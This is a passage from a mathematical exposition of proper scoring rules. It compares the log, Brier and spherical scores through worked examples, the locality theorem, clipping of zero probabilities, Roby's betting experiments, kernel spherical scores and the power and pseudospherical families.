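The first term on the right is Shannon entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, or KL divergence. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p_j/q_j gives

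Σ_j q_j ln(p_j / q_j) ≤ Σ_j (p_j − q_j) = 0,

and the left side is minus the divergence. Equality requires p_j = q_j for every class, so the log score is strictly proper.

| Forecast | Loss if class 1 occurs | If class 2 occurs | If class 3 occurs | Expected loss under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | 0.693 | 1.204 | 1.609 | 1.030 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.357 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 1.122 |

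The excess loss is 0.092. The three classes contribute −0.168, 0.122 and 0.139 to it. The overconfident forecast reduces the loss on class 1 but increases it by more on the other two classes combined.

An honest forecaster's expected loss is the entropy of their belief, which falls as the belief becomes more informative. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* concludes that when someone pays forecasters b times the logarithm of p_i, b is the price of one unit of information.

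Unlike the Brier score's excess loss, the KL divergence depends on where in the triangle the error lies. It is 0.020 when the forecast is 60% and the true probability is 50%, 0.081 when the forecast is 11% and the true probability is 1%, and 0.169 when the forecast is 1% and the true probability is 11%. The Brier score's excess loss is 0.02 in all three cases. The difference comes from the curvature of the underlying convex function. With two classes, as Painsky and Wornell show, this curvature is constant for the Brier score, while for the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at 1%.

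The last two of those errors show how the log score violates Selten's neutrality axiom. In the flood example from the previous section, the expected loss is infinite for ignoring the 10% chance and 0.105 for the false alarm.

### Soft and smoothed labels

The target can be any probability vector, not only an outcome vector. Suppose ten doctors label an X-ray, and six choose class 1, three choose class 2 and one chooses class 3. The cross-entropy with the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is the average of ten log scores, one for each doctor's label. The best forecast is still the target, but its loss is 0.898, the entropy of the target, instead of 0. Subtracting that entropy gives the KL divergence, which is minimized by the same forecast and is easier to read because its minimum is 0.

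A classifier trained on such soft labels learns whatever distribution they describe. If the labels record the doctors' votes, it learns how doctors vote, which may differ from how often patients have the disease. If the labels are another model's forecasts, it learns to copy that model's mistakes too.

Label smoothing changes the target on purpose. The trainer takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all n classes, so that a true distribution q becomes

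(1 − ε) q_j + ε/n.

With ε = 0.1 and three classes, a label for class 1 becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), and the best forecast for q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.483, 0.303, 0.213). The loss is still strictly proper for the smoothed distribution, but reporting the true distribution no longer minimises it. Subtracting ε/n from each forecast probability and dividing the result by 1 − ε recovers the original probabilities, provided the classifier has learned the smoothed target accurately.

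Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compare how strongly different scores enforce the smoothing. Their example has 100 classes, a true class that is certain before smoothing, and ε = 0.1. A model that matches the smoothed target has an expected log loss of 0.778, while one that puts all its probability on the true class has an infinite loss. Under the Brier score the losses are 0.188 and 0.198, so it enforces the smoothing only weakly.

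### The locality theorem

A local score, such as the log score, depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. The Brier score is not local, because it includes ||p||². The linear score is local but not proper. With three or more classes, the log score is the only score that is both strictly proper and local, apart from changes of scale and added constants. In the form that Dawid and colleagues state, every such score is

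S(p, i) = a_i − λ ln p_i, with λ > 0,

where the constant a_i may depend on the class that occurs but not on the forecast.

The proof is short if the score is smooth. Let f(x) be the loss after giving probability x to the class that occurred. Starting from the honest forecast q, move a tiny amount of probability from class 2 to class 1. The expected loss changes at the rate

q_1 f'(q_1) − q_2 f'(q_2).

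If this were not zero, a small change in one direction or the other would do better than reporting honestly. So q_1 f'(q_1) = q_2 f'(q_2). Class 3 has the remaining probability, so this must hold for any positive q_1 and q_2 that add up to less than 1. Therefore x f'(x) must equal the same constant, −λ, for every x between 0 and 1. Integrating f'(x) = −λ/x gives f(x) = −λ ln x plus a constant.

With two classes, q_2 must equal 1 − q_1 because there is no other class to absorb the difference. The condition then links the slope of f at x only to its slope at 1 − x, so many functions f satisfy it. Every score for two classes is local, since the probability of one class determines the probability of the other.

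Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, proved the theorem while designing tests in which students give a probability to each answer. They presented it as a negative result because it rules out all other local scores for questions with more than two answers. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, reached it while studying the design of experiments. In theory, scientists should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but they often cannot say how useful a result would be. Bernardo showed that, under a reasonable constraint on the utility function, the experiment with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest expected Shannon information.

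The 1966 proof assumes that f is differentiable everywhere. McCutcheon drops this assumption and requires only that f decrease as the probability rises and that f(1) = 0. Reporting the true probabilities must score better than any report that shifts a small amount of probability between classes, which limits how much f can change over one interval compared with another. As the shifts shrink, these limits imply that f is differentiable.

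McCutcheon also shows that this fails with two classes. One counterexample is (1 − x)², plus 3 if x is below 1/3, 1 if x is from 1/3 to 2/3, and nothing if x is higher. This score jumps twice but is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q, the expected addition is 3q for a forecast below 1/3, 1 for a forecast from 1/3 to 2/3, and 3(1 − q) for a forecast above 2/3. The smallest of these is always the one for the range that contains q.

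### Whether a score should be local

The theorem settles the choice of score only for people who want locality. McCutcheon's main argument for locality uses a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a die is rolled. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy divides the rest into 0.1 for "tails, then a six" and 0.2 for "tails, then another number", and Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads, so the die is not rolled. Amy's Brier score is still worse than Beatrice's, 0.14 against 0.135, because of how she divided the probability of tails. Under the log score, both get 0.357.

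One objection to local scores is that some wrong answers are worse than others. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, gives the example of an exam where one wrong answer comes from a slip in calculation and another from a basic misunderstanding. A local score does not distinguish between them, but neither do the Brier and spherical scores, because they treat all the classes that did not occur the same way. The objection is therefore an argument for a score designed around the distances between classes.

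Locality also makes it practical to score forecasts with a huge number of possible outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 players can turn out in 2⁶³ ways, too many for anyone to write down a probability for each. Under the log score, the forecaster only needs to give a probability for each of the 63 matches, knowing the results of earlier rounds, because the 63 log scores add up to the log score of the whole tournament.

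The Brier score does not add up in this way, as another of McCutcheon's examples shows. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat rain in the two cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the yes/no Brier scores for the two cities gives 0.500 and 0.484, so the second forecaster does better. Scoring the forecasts over the four combinations of rain and no rain gives 0.750 and 0.844, so the first does better. The log scores are 1.386 and 1.322 with both methods.

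McCutcheon uses the same feature to argue against Selten's neutrality axiom. Suppose one forecaster says 50% for an event with a 25% chance, and another says 25% for an independent event with a 50% chance. The Brier score gives each an excess loss of 0.125, as neutrality requires. If each also gives the correct probability for the other's event, the excess losses over the four combinations of outcomes fall to 0.063 and 0.078, which are no longer equal. Under the log score, the excess losses are 0.131 and 0.144, with or without the extra forecasts.

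Text works like the tournament. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, and a Brier score for the whole text would need the probability of every one. Shao and colleagues see this as the main reason why language models train on the log score. To use another score, they apply it to each token separately. (The log score also has a convenient gradient with respect to the logits, which is the forecast minus the outcome vector.)

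Even a local score needs the probabilities to sum to 1, which is hard to ensure in some models. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) discusses a looser kind of locality that avoids the problem. Dawid and colleagues use such a score to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Someone catches fish one at a time, tags them and throws them back. Fish that are never caught leave no record, so the model has to rescale its probabilities to cover only the caught fish, and the maximum likelihood equation then has no explicit solution. A score that compares only the probabilities of neighbouring counts, where a count is the number of times a fish is caught, gives a simple formula. If 100 catches produce 60 different fish, 35 of them caught only once, the estimated number of catches per fish is (100 − 35)/60, or 1.083, which implies about 92 fish in the lake. Maximum likelihood, solved numerically,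 gives about 89.

### Bayes factors

The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is, up to sign, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds that one forecaster's probabilities are the right ones. The factor is the product of the daily ratios between the probabilities they gave to the class that occurred. For the overconfident forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) relative to the honest forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the ratio is 1.4 when class 1 occurs, 2/3 for class 2 and 1/2 for class 3. If the classes occur five, three and two times in ten days, the factor is 0.40, or 2.5 to 1 for the honest forecaster. Its logarithm is −0.92, so the total log scores differ by 0.92. After 100 days with the same class frequencies, the odds are about 10,000 to 1.

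As McCutcheon points out, a score must be local if it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Bayes factor, because the Bayes factor uses only the probabilities they gave to what happened.

Bickel used these factors to weight the students in a class of 40 at Texas A&M University. Each started with a weight of 2.5%. After every quiz, Bickel multiplied each student's weight by the probability the student had assigned to the correct answer, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. After six quizzes, the best student had a weight of just over 8% and the worst 0.013%, a gap of about 6.4 in total log score. On the midterm exam, the average student scored 35 out of 100. A simple average of everyone's probabilities would have scored 61, and the weighted average 68.

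### Probability zero

If a forecaster gives probability 0 to a class that then occurs, the log score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Shuford and colleagues rejected the log score for this reason after proving their theorem. McCutcheon quotes them asking how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity.

Bickel graded a 15-question exam with a logarithmic score. Each answer earned a maximum of 6.67 points for certainty in the correct option and 0 for a uniform forecast over the four options. Students who gave the correct answer a probability of 0 had to drop the course or fail it. To prevent accidents, they could sign a "safe harbor" statement, which replaced every zero with a small number of their own choice. A student who chose 0.001 lost about 27 points if an answer they had given a zero was correct, which was a substantial penalty but not enough to fail the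 course.

When students objected that they believed an answer was impossible, Bickel asked whether they had ever been sure of something and been wrong. Bayesians follow Cromwell's rule against giving anything possible a probability of 0, because no evidence can raise it afterwards. McCutcheon defends the penalty by arguing that someone who really gives an event a probability of 0 would bet any amount against it.

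Both replies assume that the forecaster means zero literally. A weather service that rounds to whole percentages announces 0% when it believes 0.4%, and the log score then gives an infinite loss if the event occurs. A model can also produce a zero just because its data contain no instance of the event. If a ten-day record contains no snow, the maximum likelihood estimate, which minimises the log score on that record, gives snow a probability of 0, and the first snowfall afterwards brings an infinite loss.

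Over five semesters, 1,030 of Bickel's students made 61,800 probability assignments. Most groups of assignments were close to calibrated, but those below 5% and above 90% were miscalibrated by more than chance would explain, and the log score is most severe at those probabilities.

### Selten's objections

Selten called the log score's treatment of zeros an "unforgivable sin" rule. If a theory assigns probability zero to something that then happens, its score is infinite regardless of its other predictions. Two theories that each make one such mistake therefore tie, even if one was far better on every other case.

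Selten also objected that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. He called a score hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance while the expected excess loss from using one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. The log score has this property. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 10⁻⁵ and another gives it 10⁻¹⁰. If the event happens, their losses are 11.5 and 23.0. Selten thought that researchers seldom have good reasons to choose one of these probabilities over the other, so the comparison of two theories could depend on an arbitrary choice.

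McCutcheon replies that the event hardly ever happens. If its true probability is 10⁻⁵, announcing 10⁻¹⁰ instead adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss. To add 1, the forecaster would have to announce a probability with more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point. Where small probabilities are common, as in the tournament, they are products of ordinary probabilities, and a forecaster can have good reasons for each factor.

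The reply is about averages, but real tests are finite. If the rare event happens, the gap of 11.5 is as large as the expected difference between the honest and the overconfident forecaster over 125 days, so one such event can decide the ranking in a test with a few hundred cases.

### Clipping

A common remedy is to clip the probabilities, replacing any value below a threshold ε with ε before taking the logarithm. The loss then cannot exceed −ln ε, which is 34.5 for ε = 10⁻¹⁵. But the clipped score is no longer proper. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a forecaster believes that the chance of snow is 0.1%. The honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.0056. A forecast of 0% has the same loss if it snows, since both forecasts are clipped to 1%, and a slightly lower loss if it does not, so its expected loss is 0.0046.

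The incentive also applies to some events with a probability above the threshold ε. When a forecaster moves a small probability q > ε from a rare class to the other classes, the other classes' contribution to the expected loss falls by about q, and the rare class's contribution rises by q ln(q/ε). The total falls as long as q is below about 2.7ε. The net reduction never exceeds roughly ε, however, so with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ no forecaster has a practical reason to misreport.

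Some software also lowers probabilities above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. With two classes, this removes the incentive to misreport, because an honest forecast below ε is raised to ε, the best forecast still available. The score is then proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below ε receive the same loss. Bickel's safe harbor distorts incentives less than ordinary clipping because it changes only the zeros. Students who think every answer has some chance can report their probabilities and receive the ordinary log score, and they cannot improve their expected score by reporting a zero instead.

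The choice of threshold can still determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose forecaster A's log loss is 0.02 lower than B's on each of 999 cases, about 20 in total, but A gave probability 0 to the outcome of the remaining case. A's loss on that case is 34.5 if ε is 10⁻¹⁵, which makes A worse overall, but only 16.1 if ε is 10⁻⁷, which leaves A ahead.

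## The spherical score and the direction of a forecast

The spherical score cannot produce an infinite loss, so it needs no clipping. Like the Brier score, it can be seen as a repair of the linear score. Instead of subtracting a penalty for concentrated forecasts, as the Brier score does, it divides p_i by ||p||:

S(p, i) = 1 − p_i / ||p||.

If we draw the forecast as an arrow from the origin, the divisor ||p|| is the arrow's length. With three classes, the length ranges from 0.577 for a uniform forecast to 1 for a certain one. The loss is 0 if the forecast gave probability 1 to the class that occurred, and 1 if it gave that class probability 0.

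### Roby's bets

The psychologist Thornton Roby used the score to pay students for their bets. In *Belief States* (1964), he proposed describing an opinion as a list of probabilities over the possible answers. A sceptic about who wrote Shakespeare's works might give 0.1 to Shakespeare, 0.2 each to Bacon and de Vere, 0.5 to some other individual and 0 to a committee. Roby thought such lists could be used to measure how far a group agrees, or how much one person's opinion influences another's. He followed this with a journal article in 1965, the year to which Shao and colleagues date the score.

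To find out whether people can produce sensible lists, Roby gave 24 college students a task with an urn of seven chips, of which 2, 3, 4 or 5 were equally likely to be blue. The students saw twenty draws of one chip, and each chip went back into the urn before the next draw. On each draw, they spread a bet of 12 cents over the four possible numbers of blue chips. Only one of the twenty bets counted, and the students did not learn which one until the end. The payoff, in dollars, was the bet on the correct number divided by the square root of the sum of the squared bets. For bets of 6, 3, 2 and 1 cents, the squares add up to 50 and the square root is 7.07, so the payoff is 85 cents if the 6-cent bet is on the correct number.

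| Bets in cents | Payoff if the first number is correct | Second | Third | Fourth | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (6, 3, 2, 1) | 85 | 42 | 28 | 14 | 59 |
| (12, 0, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The last column is calculated using true probabilities of 6/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12, so the second row is the honest bet. Betting everything on the favourite earns no more on average than spreading the money evenly.

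The average bets came close to the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. After fourteen draws in the fifth run, bets matching the rule would have been about 9.1, 2.6, 0.3 and 0 cents, and the students' averages were 9.0, 2.3, 0.2 and 0.2. But many students were overconfident. Roby measured this with Shannon entropy, which is lower for more concentrated bets. In the second run, the bets of all 24 students had lower entropy than the evidence justified on at least half of the draws, compared with those of 11 students in the fifth run.

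Roby thought that some students had a "sporting" attitude, and suggested paying for several draws instead of one. The payment terms may also have contributed. Each run cost 50 cents, which does not change the best bet, but students who finished all five runs with a net loss did not have to pay the loss. Anyone close to zero therefore had a reason to gamble, even though the score is proper.

### From the triangle to the sphere

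Dividing a forecast by its length keeps its direction and moves it to a distance of 1 from the origin. With three classes, the flat triangle of forecasts becomes one eighth of the surface of a sphere, which explains the score's name. The corners stay in place, and the centre moves the farthest.

The forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has length 0.735, and dividing it by that length gives (0.953, 0.272, 0.136). These coordinates are the rewards for the three classes, and subtracting them from 1 gives the losses. Each coordinate is also the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the axis for that class. The angles are 17.7° for class 1, 74.2° for class 2 and 82.2° for class 3. The loss rises from 0 at an angle of 0° to 1 at 90°.

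The proof that the score is strictly proper uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ_j p_j q_j ≤ ||p|| ||q||,

where the two sides are equal only if p and q are proportional. To see why it holds, divide p and q by their lengths to get u and v. Then ||u − v||² = 2 − 2 Σ_j u_j v_j. A squared distance cannot be negative, so Σ_j u_j v_j is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if u = v.

The expected reward of forecast p under q is Σ_j p_j q_j / ||p||. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ||q||, with equality only when p and q are proportional. Since both sum to 1, they must then be equal, so only the honest forecast p = q maximizes the expected reward.

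With t for the angle between p and q, the sum Σ_j p_j q_j equals ||p|| ||q|| cos t, so the expected loss is

S(p, q) = 1 − ||q|| cos t = (1 − ||q||) + ||q|| (1 − cos t).

The first part is the entropy and the second is the excess loss.

| Forecast | Loss if class 1 occurs | If class 2 occurs | If class 3 occurs | Expected loss under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | 0.189 | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.384 |
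| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.047 | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.415 |

Here q has length 0.616, and the angle between the two forecasts is 18.3°, which has a cosine of 0.949. The excess loss is therefore 0.616 × (1 − 0.949), or 0.031.

In the McCarthy–Savage theorem, the convex function for the spherical score is the Euclidean length of the forecast vector. With two classes, it is G(r) = √(r² + (1 − r)²), whose graph is part of a hyperbola.

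### Which angle the score measures

The spherical score for a single case is the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the outcome vector, so anyone can compute it without knowing the true probabilities. Yu, Song and colleagues show in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (2021) that the expected score is ||q|| cos t, where ||q|| is the length of the true distribution and t is the angle between that distribution and the forecast. Shao and colleagues describe the score as the cosine similarity between the predicted and the true probabilities, which is only loosely correct because even the expected score includes the factor ||q||.

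For any one true distribution, the factor ||q|| does not affect which forecast is better, but it can change the ranking of forecasters when the true distribution varies from case to case. Suppose half of all cases are certain to be class 1, and the three classes are equally likely in the other half. Forecaster A is exactly right on the certain cases and off by 20° on the rest. Forecaster B is off by 18° on the certain cases and exactly right on the rest. B has the higher average cosine, 0.976 against 0.970. But A has the lower average excess loss, 0.017 against 0.024, because an error of a given angle adds more loss when the true distribution is concentrated.

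The distinction also matters for training on soft labels. Suppose that for X-rays that look alike, the target is (1, 0) half the time and (0.5, 0.5) the other half, for an average of (0.75, 0.25). A classifier that minimises the expected spherical loss learns that average. One that maximises the average cosine between its forecast and the target learns (0.707, 0.293), because the cosine divides each target by its length, which gives concentrated targets less weight.

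### Forecasts that need not sum to 1

Multiplying every number in a forecast by 10 also multiplies its length by 10, so the spherical score depends only on the ratios between the numbers. This let Roby calculate payoffs directly from the cents. With the log score, the forecaster has to make the numbers sum to 1 first, because multiplying them all by 10 would lower the log loss by 2.303.

Unnormalised forecasts arise naturally from Bayes' rule. Roby gave an example in a 1962 talk, printed in Hunt and Zink's *Predecisional Processes in Decision Making* (1964). One of three drawers contains two black tokens, one contains two white tokens, and one contains a token of each colour. The six possible orders of the drawers are equally likely. Someone draws a black token from the top drawer. This had a probability of 1 under two of the orders, 1/2 under two others and 0 under the remaining two, so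 the six orders now have the weights (1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Dividing by their sum, 3, turns the weights into probabilities. The spherical loss is the same with or without this step. If the first order is the true one, the loss is 0.368.

For a short list like this one, the property saves little work, since adding up the weights is no harder than adding up their squares. It matters more for models with a huge number of possible outcomes. Yu and colleagues train models that assign a positive weight to every possible image. Calculating the log score requires the sum of all these weights, which is usually impractical to compute.

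The spherical score avoids that sum, but its divisor contains the sum of the squared weights. Yu and colleagues use images generated by the model to estimate how this second sum affects training. In their experiments, the method produced better images than maximum likelihood and was more robust to contaminated training data. It applies to the whole pseudospherical family, in which the exponent can vary. Du notes that the spherical score is the case with exponent 2.

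Because of the same property, the score cannot detect probabilities that fail to sum to 1. It gives (0.35, 0.1, 0.05) the same loss as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). This matters when a score is used to test whether beliefs are coherent.

### Why the divisor is the length

Other divisors, such as the largest probability in the forecast, would also penalise concentration. Selten's axioms single out the Brier score, and the locality theorem singles out the log score. *A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* (Jose, 2009) likewise gives an axiomatic characterisation of the spherical score, along with new geometric interpretations.

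The paper's keywords include "proportionality", and a simple condition of that kind is enough to show why the divisor has to be the length. Suppose the rewards for the classes are proportional to their probabilities, so that the reward for class i is c(p) p_i for some smooth positive function c. Starting from the honest forecast q, change each probability by a small amount d_j, with the changes adding up to 0. The expected reward then changes by approximately

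||q||² × (change in c) + c(q) Σ_j q_j d_j.

As in the proof of the locality theorem, this must be zero if the score is proper. The sum Σ_j q_j d_j is ||q|| times the change in length. So c must fall by 1% whenever the length rises by 1%, which means c is a constant divided by the length. Unlike the locality theorem, this argument also works with two classes.

Dividing the forecast by its length makes the squares of the rewards add up to 1. In effect, the forecaster picks any point on the eighth of the sphere and receives the coordinate for the class that occurs. The expected reward is highest at the point in the direction of q.

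### Where errors cost most

Under the spherical score, the loss from a single mistake is at most 1, however confident the forecaster was. Some theoretical results depend on such a limit. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) covers scores that are bounded or that change at a limited rate as the forecast changes, and it excludes the log score because log loss can be infinite.

The spherical score also penalizes errors in small probabilities lightly. With two classes, forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% gives an excess loss of 0.0137. The excess loss is only 0.0063 for forecasting 11% when the truth is 1%, and 0.0057 for forecasting 1% when the truth is 11%. Under the Brier score, all three errors have the same excess loss, and under the log score, the two errors at low probabilities have the largest.

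The spherical score's sensitivity again follows from the curvature of its convex function, which can be explained geometrically. The uniform forecast has the shortest arrow, and a sideways step of a given size turns a shorter arrow through a larger angle. For a small step at right angles to q, the excess loss is about the step's squared length divided by 2||q||.

With two classes, the curvature falls from 2.83 at a probability of 50% to 1 at 0% or 100%. The difference grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, the uniform forecast has length 0.1, and a small error there reduces the expected score by at least ten times as much as an error of the same size near certainty. This is useful for rewarding forecasters who detect slight differences between classes, but not for getting rare events right.

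The spherical score fails Selten's neutrality axiom because its excess loss is not symmetric. Exchanging p and q leaves the angle unchanged but replaces the factor ||q|| with ||p||, so the excess loss is larger when the truth is the more concentrated of the two distributions. In the flood example, forecasting no chance of a flood when the chance is 10% has an excess loss of 0.0055, while forecasting 10% when a flood is impossible has one of 0.0061. The score therefore penalizes the false alarm slightly more than the missed risk, whereas most people who have to decide on precautions would want the reverse.

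The score is not local either, because dividing by the length makes the reward depend on every probability in the forecast. In McCutcheon's coin example, Amy and Beatrice both gave heads a probability of 0.7 but divided the probability of tails differently. When the coin lands heads, Amy's spherical loss is 0.047, and Beatrice's is lower, at 0.043, because she spread the remaining probability more evenly.

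The spherical score's units are harder to interpret than those of the other two scores. A Brier excess loss is a squared error in probability, and a log excess loss converts into extra bits, but a spherical excess loss of 0.031 has no comparable everyday meaning. Converting it into an angle requires the length of the true distribution, which is unknown for real data. Roby's payoffs express the loss in money. With a maximum payoff of one dollar, the honest forecaster in the running example expects 62 cents and the overconfident one 59.

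### Scoring generated samples

The squared length ||p||² is the probability that two independent draws from the forecast give the same class. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this is 0.54. The formula can therefore use samples instead of a list of probabilities, which is useful for image generators because they produce examples without giving their probabilities.

Two generated images are almost never identical, so the sample version replaces "same class" with a measure of similarity (a kernel). The reward is the average similarity between the generated samples and the real outcome, divided by the square root of the average similarity between pairs of generated samples. Gruber (2025) calls this the kernel spherical score in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* and credits it to Huszár in 2013. If the similarity is 1 for the same class and 0 otherwise, the kernel score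 reduces to the ordinary spherical score. The Cauchy–Schwarz proof still works if the kernel distinguishes any two distributions.

A kernel can also give partial credit for near misses, which none of the three standard scores does. Suppose the classes are sun, cloud and rain, with a similarity of 0.5 between cloud and each of the other two, and 0 between sun and rain. For a forecast of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the kernel reduces the loss from 0.728 to 0.283 if the day is cloudy, but only from 0.864 to 0.761 if it rains.

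Roby had wanted partial credit of this kind in the 1962 talk, where he defined two measures of a belief. "Validity" is the average similarity between the states a person considers possible and the true state, weighted by the person's probabilities. "Compactness" is the average similarity among the states the person considers possible, weighted in the same way. Dividing validity by the square root of compactness gives the formula for the kernel spherical score. If no two states are at all similar, this formula gives the payoff from the 1964 experiment.

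"Kernel score" usually refers to a generalisation of the Brier score. The kernel spherical score is not a kernel score in this sense, because its excess loss is not symmetric. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric excess loss only if it is a kernel score, up to a term that depends only on the outcome.

Gruber uses the score to find which part of an image a generator gets wrong. The method relies on spherical rewards multiplying when events are independent. In the New York and Tokyo example, where it rains in both cities, the forecaster who said 1/2 for each city gets a reward of 0.707 for each, and the forecaster who said 1/3 and 4/5 gets 0.447 and 0.970. The products, 0.500 and 0.434, are the rewards for the forecasts over all four combinations of rain and no rain, so the first forecaster does better. Adding the two cities' losses instead gives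 0.586 and 0.583, which puts the second forecaster ahead.

For images, Gruber first groups the pixels into regions that vary independently. The expected reward for the whole image is then the product of the rewards for the regions, so a drop in one region's reward shows where the generator is failing. Gruber tried this on generated faces and chest X-rays. The method works only if the images have such regions, and Gruber points out that a collection of images of all human organs might not, because organs of different shapes could appear anywhere.

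## How the three scores are related

The table gives the formulas for the three scores. The sums run over all n classes, and t is the angle between p and q. The last row is for the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if class i occurs | 1 − 2p_i + Σ p_j² | −ln p_i | 1 − p_i / √(Σ p_j²) |
| Range | 0 to 2 | 0 to infinity | 0 to 1 |
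| Entropy at q | 1 − Σ q_j² | −Σ q_j ln q_j | 1 − √(Σ q_j²) |
| Entropy if all n classes are equally likely | 1 − 1/n | ln n | 1 − 1/√n |
| Excess loss of p under q | Σ (p_j − q_j)² | Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j) | √(Σ q_j²) × (1 − cos t) |
| Local with three or more classes | No | Yes | No |
| Excess loss unchanged if p and q swap | Yes | No | No |
| Excess loss in the example | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.031 |

The numbers in the last row are on different scales, so they do not show that the log score is the strictest. The scores can differ meaningfully in how heavily they penalize one error relative to another.

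The Brier and spherical entropies both depend on q only through its length, so they always rank two distributions by uncertainty in the same order. Shannon entropy can rank them differently. For example, for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the Brier entropies are 0.500 and 0.465 and the spherical entropies are 0.293 and 0.269, so both rank the second distribution as less uncertain. The Shannon entropies are 0.693 and 0.819, which reverses the order, because ruling a class out completely has a larger effect on Shannon entropy.

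### Two families that meet at the log score

The Brier and spherical scores each belong to a family of strictly proper scores with an adjustable exponent b > 1. The power score is

(1 − p_i^(b−1)) / (b − 1) − (1 − Σ_j p_j^b) / b.

This score is half the Brier score when b = 2. Dawid and Musio call the general form the Tsallis score and note that it is essentially the density power score, which statisticians use to fit models to contaminated data.

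The other family is the pseudospherical one, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Good in 1971. Its reward is p_i^(b−1) / ||p||_b^(b−1), where ||p||_b is the sum of the p_j^b raised to the power 1/b. At b = 2 this is the spherical reward. As b falls to 1, the reward tends to 1 for every forecast that gives the observed class a positive probability, which makes it useless as it stands. Subtracting it from 1 and dividing by b − 1 gives a loss that stays informative:

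(1 − (p_i / ||p||_b)^(b−1)) / (b − 1).

Both families tend to the log score as b tends to 1. If h = b − 1 and x is positive, then x^h = e^(h ln x), which is about 1 + h ln x when h is small, so (1 − x^h)/h tends to −ln x. For x = 0.1, for example, it is 1.37 at h = 0.5, 2.06 at h = 0.1 and 2.28 at h = 0.01, approaching −ln 0.1, which is about 2.30. The remaining parts of the formulas disappear because Σ_j p_j^b tends to Σ_j p_j, which is 1, and ||p||_b also tends to 1. Only those parts involved the other classes, so the limit is local. With three or more classes, no other member of either family is local.

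The excess loss in the running example shows how closely the families follow each other on the way down.

| Exponent b | Power score | Pseudospherical score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 (half the Brier score) | 0.031 (spherical) |
| 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| 1.1 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Limit at 1 | 0.092 (log) | 0.092 (log) |

The pseudospherical and power families behave differently as the exponent grows. In the pseudospherical family, ||p||_b approaches the largest probability in the forecast, so the score approaches accuracy, with a reward of 1 if the most likely class occurs and 0 otherwise. At b = 10, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) already earns more than 0.9999 if class 1 occurs and less than 0.0001 if it does not. The score is still strictly proper, but the penalty for many wrong forecasts is too small to notice. For the power family, Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper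 scoring rule* that, with two classes and a large exponent, only extreme forecasts influence the ranking.

### Small errors

Suppose a forecast is nearly right, and let d = p − q be the error in each probability. For the log score, p_j/q_j = 1 + d_j/q_j, and ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 for small x. The linear terms cancel because the errors sum to 0, and the quadratic terms give the first line below. The Brier line is exact. The spherical line follows from expanding the cosine.

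- Log: Σ_j d_j² / (2q_j)
- Brier: ||d||²
- Spherical: (||d||² − (d·q)² / ||q||²) / (2||q||), where d·q is Σ_j d_j q_j

The spherical numerator is the squared length of the component of d perpendicular to q, because the component along q does not change the forecast's direction.

These approximations are accurate only when the errors are small compared with the probabilities. In the running example, they give 0.082 for the log score and 0.043 for the spherical score, but the exact values are 0.092 and 0.031. If the forecast were a tenth as far from q, at (0.52, 0.29, 0.19), both approximations would be within 3% of the exact values.

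At the centre of the triangle, every q_j is 1/n and d·q is 0, so all three expressions are multiples of ||d||². With three classes, the log excess loss is 1.5 times the Brier excess loss and the spherical excess loss is 0.87 times it, whatever the direction of the error. When the forecast and true probabilities are both near the centre, the three excess losses therefore differ by little more than constant factors, but this is not true near a corner.

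| True distribution | Direction of the small error | Log ÷ Brier | Spherical ÷ Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Any | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | From class 1 to class 2 | 25 | 0.26 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | From class 2 to class 3 | 50 | 0.51 |

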